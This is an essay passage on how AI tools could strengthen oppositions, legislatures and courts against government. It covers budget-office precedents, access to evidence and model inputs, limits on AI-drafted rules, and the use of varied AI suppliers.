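AI could also help the institutions that are supposed to check a government. Ministers have thousands of officials, while an opposition party may have a few dozen researchers. A system that reads 8,000 documents in an afternoon would help the researchers more, because they could never have read them all themselves. If ministers publish a simulation to support a policy, the opposition could rerun it with different weights and show where the recommendation changes.

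In 1974 the US Congress created its own office of budget analysts, the Congressional Budget Office, partly because it did not want to depend on President Nixon's staff for budget figures. The office cannot block a budget, but a president can no longer present the only detailed estimate. An equivalent for AI would give a legislature's committees their own models, computers and technical staff, with funding that the executive could not cut.

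Courts could gain power too. In the case about cancelled humanities grants, AI could have searched the government's documents in minutes. But the government handed over almost none of them at first, so the judge's power to order a proper search mattered more than how fast the documents could be read. Equal access therefore has to include the evidence, prompts and results that ministers used, as well as the model.

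A ministry may gain power over parliament even if both have the same AI tools. It could use AI to draft more rules than a committee could debate, even with AI summaries. Parliament could respond by limiting how many rules a minister may introduce in a month, or by letting rules lapse unless members vote for them. At least one of these institutions should also use a different AI supplier, so that they don't all share the same errors. These arrangements are easiest to introduce while the government still needs parliament to pass its budget and laws.
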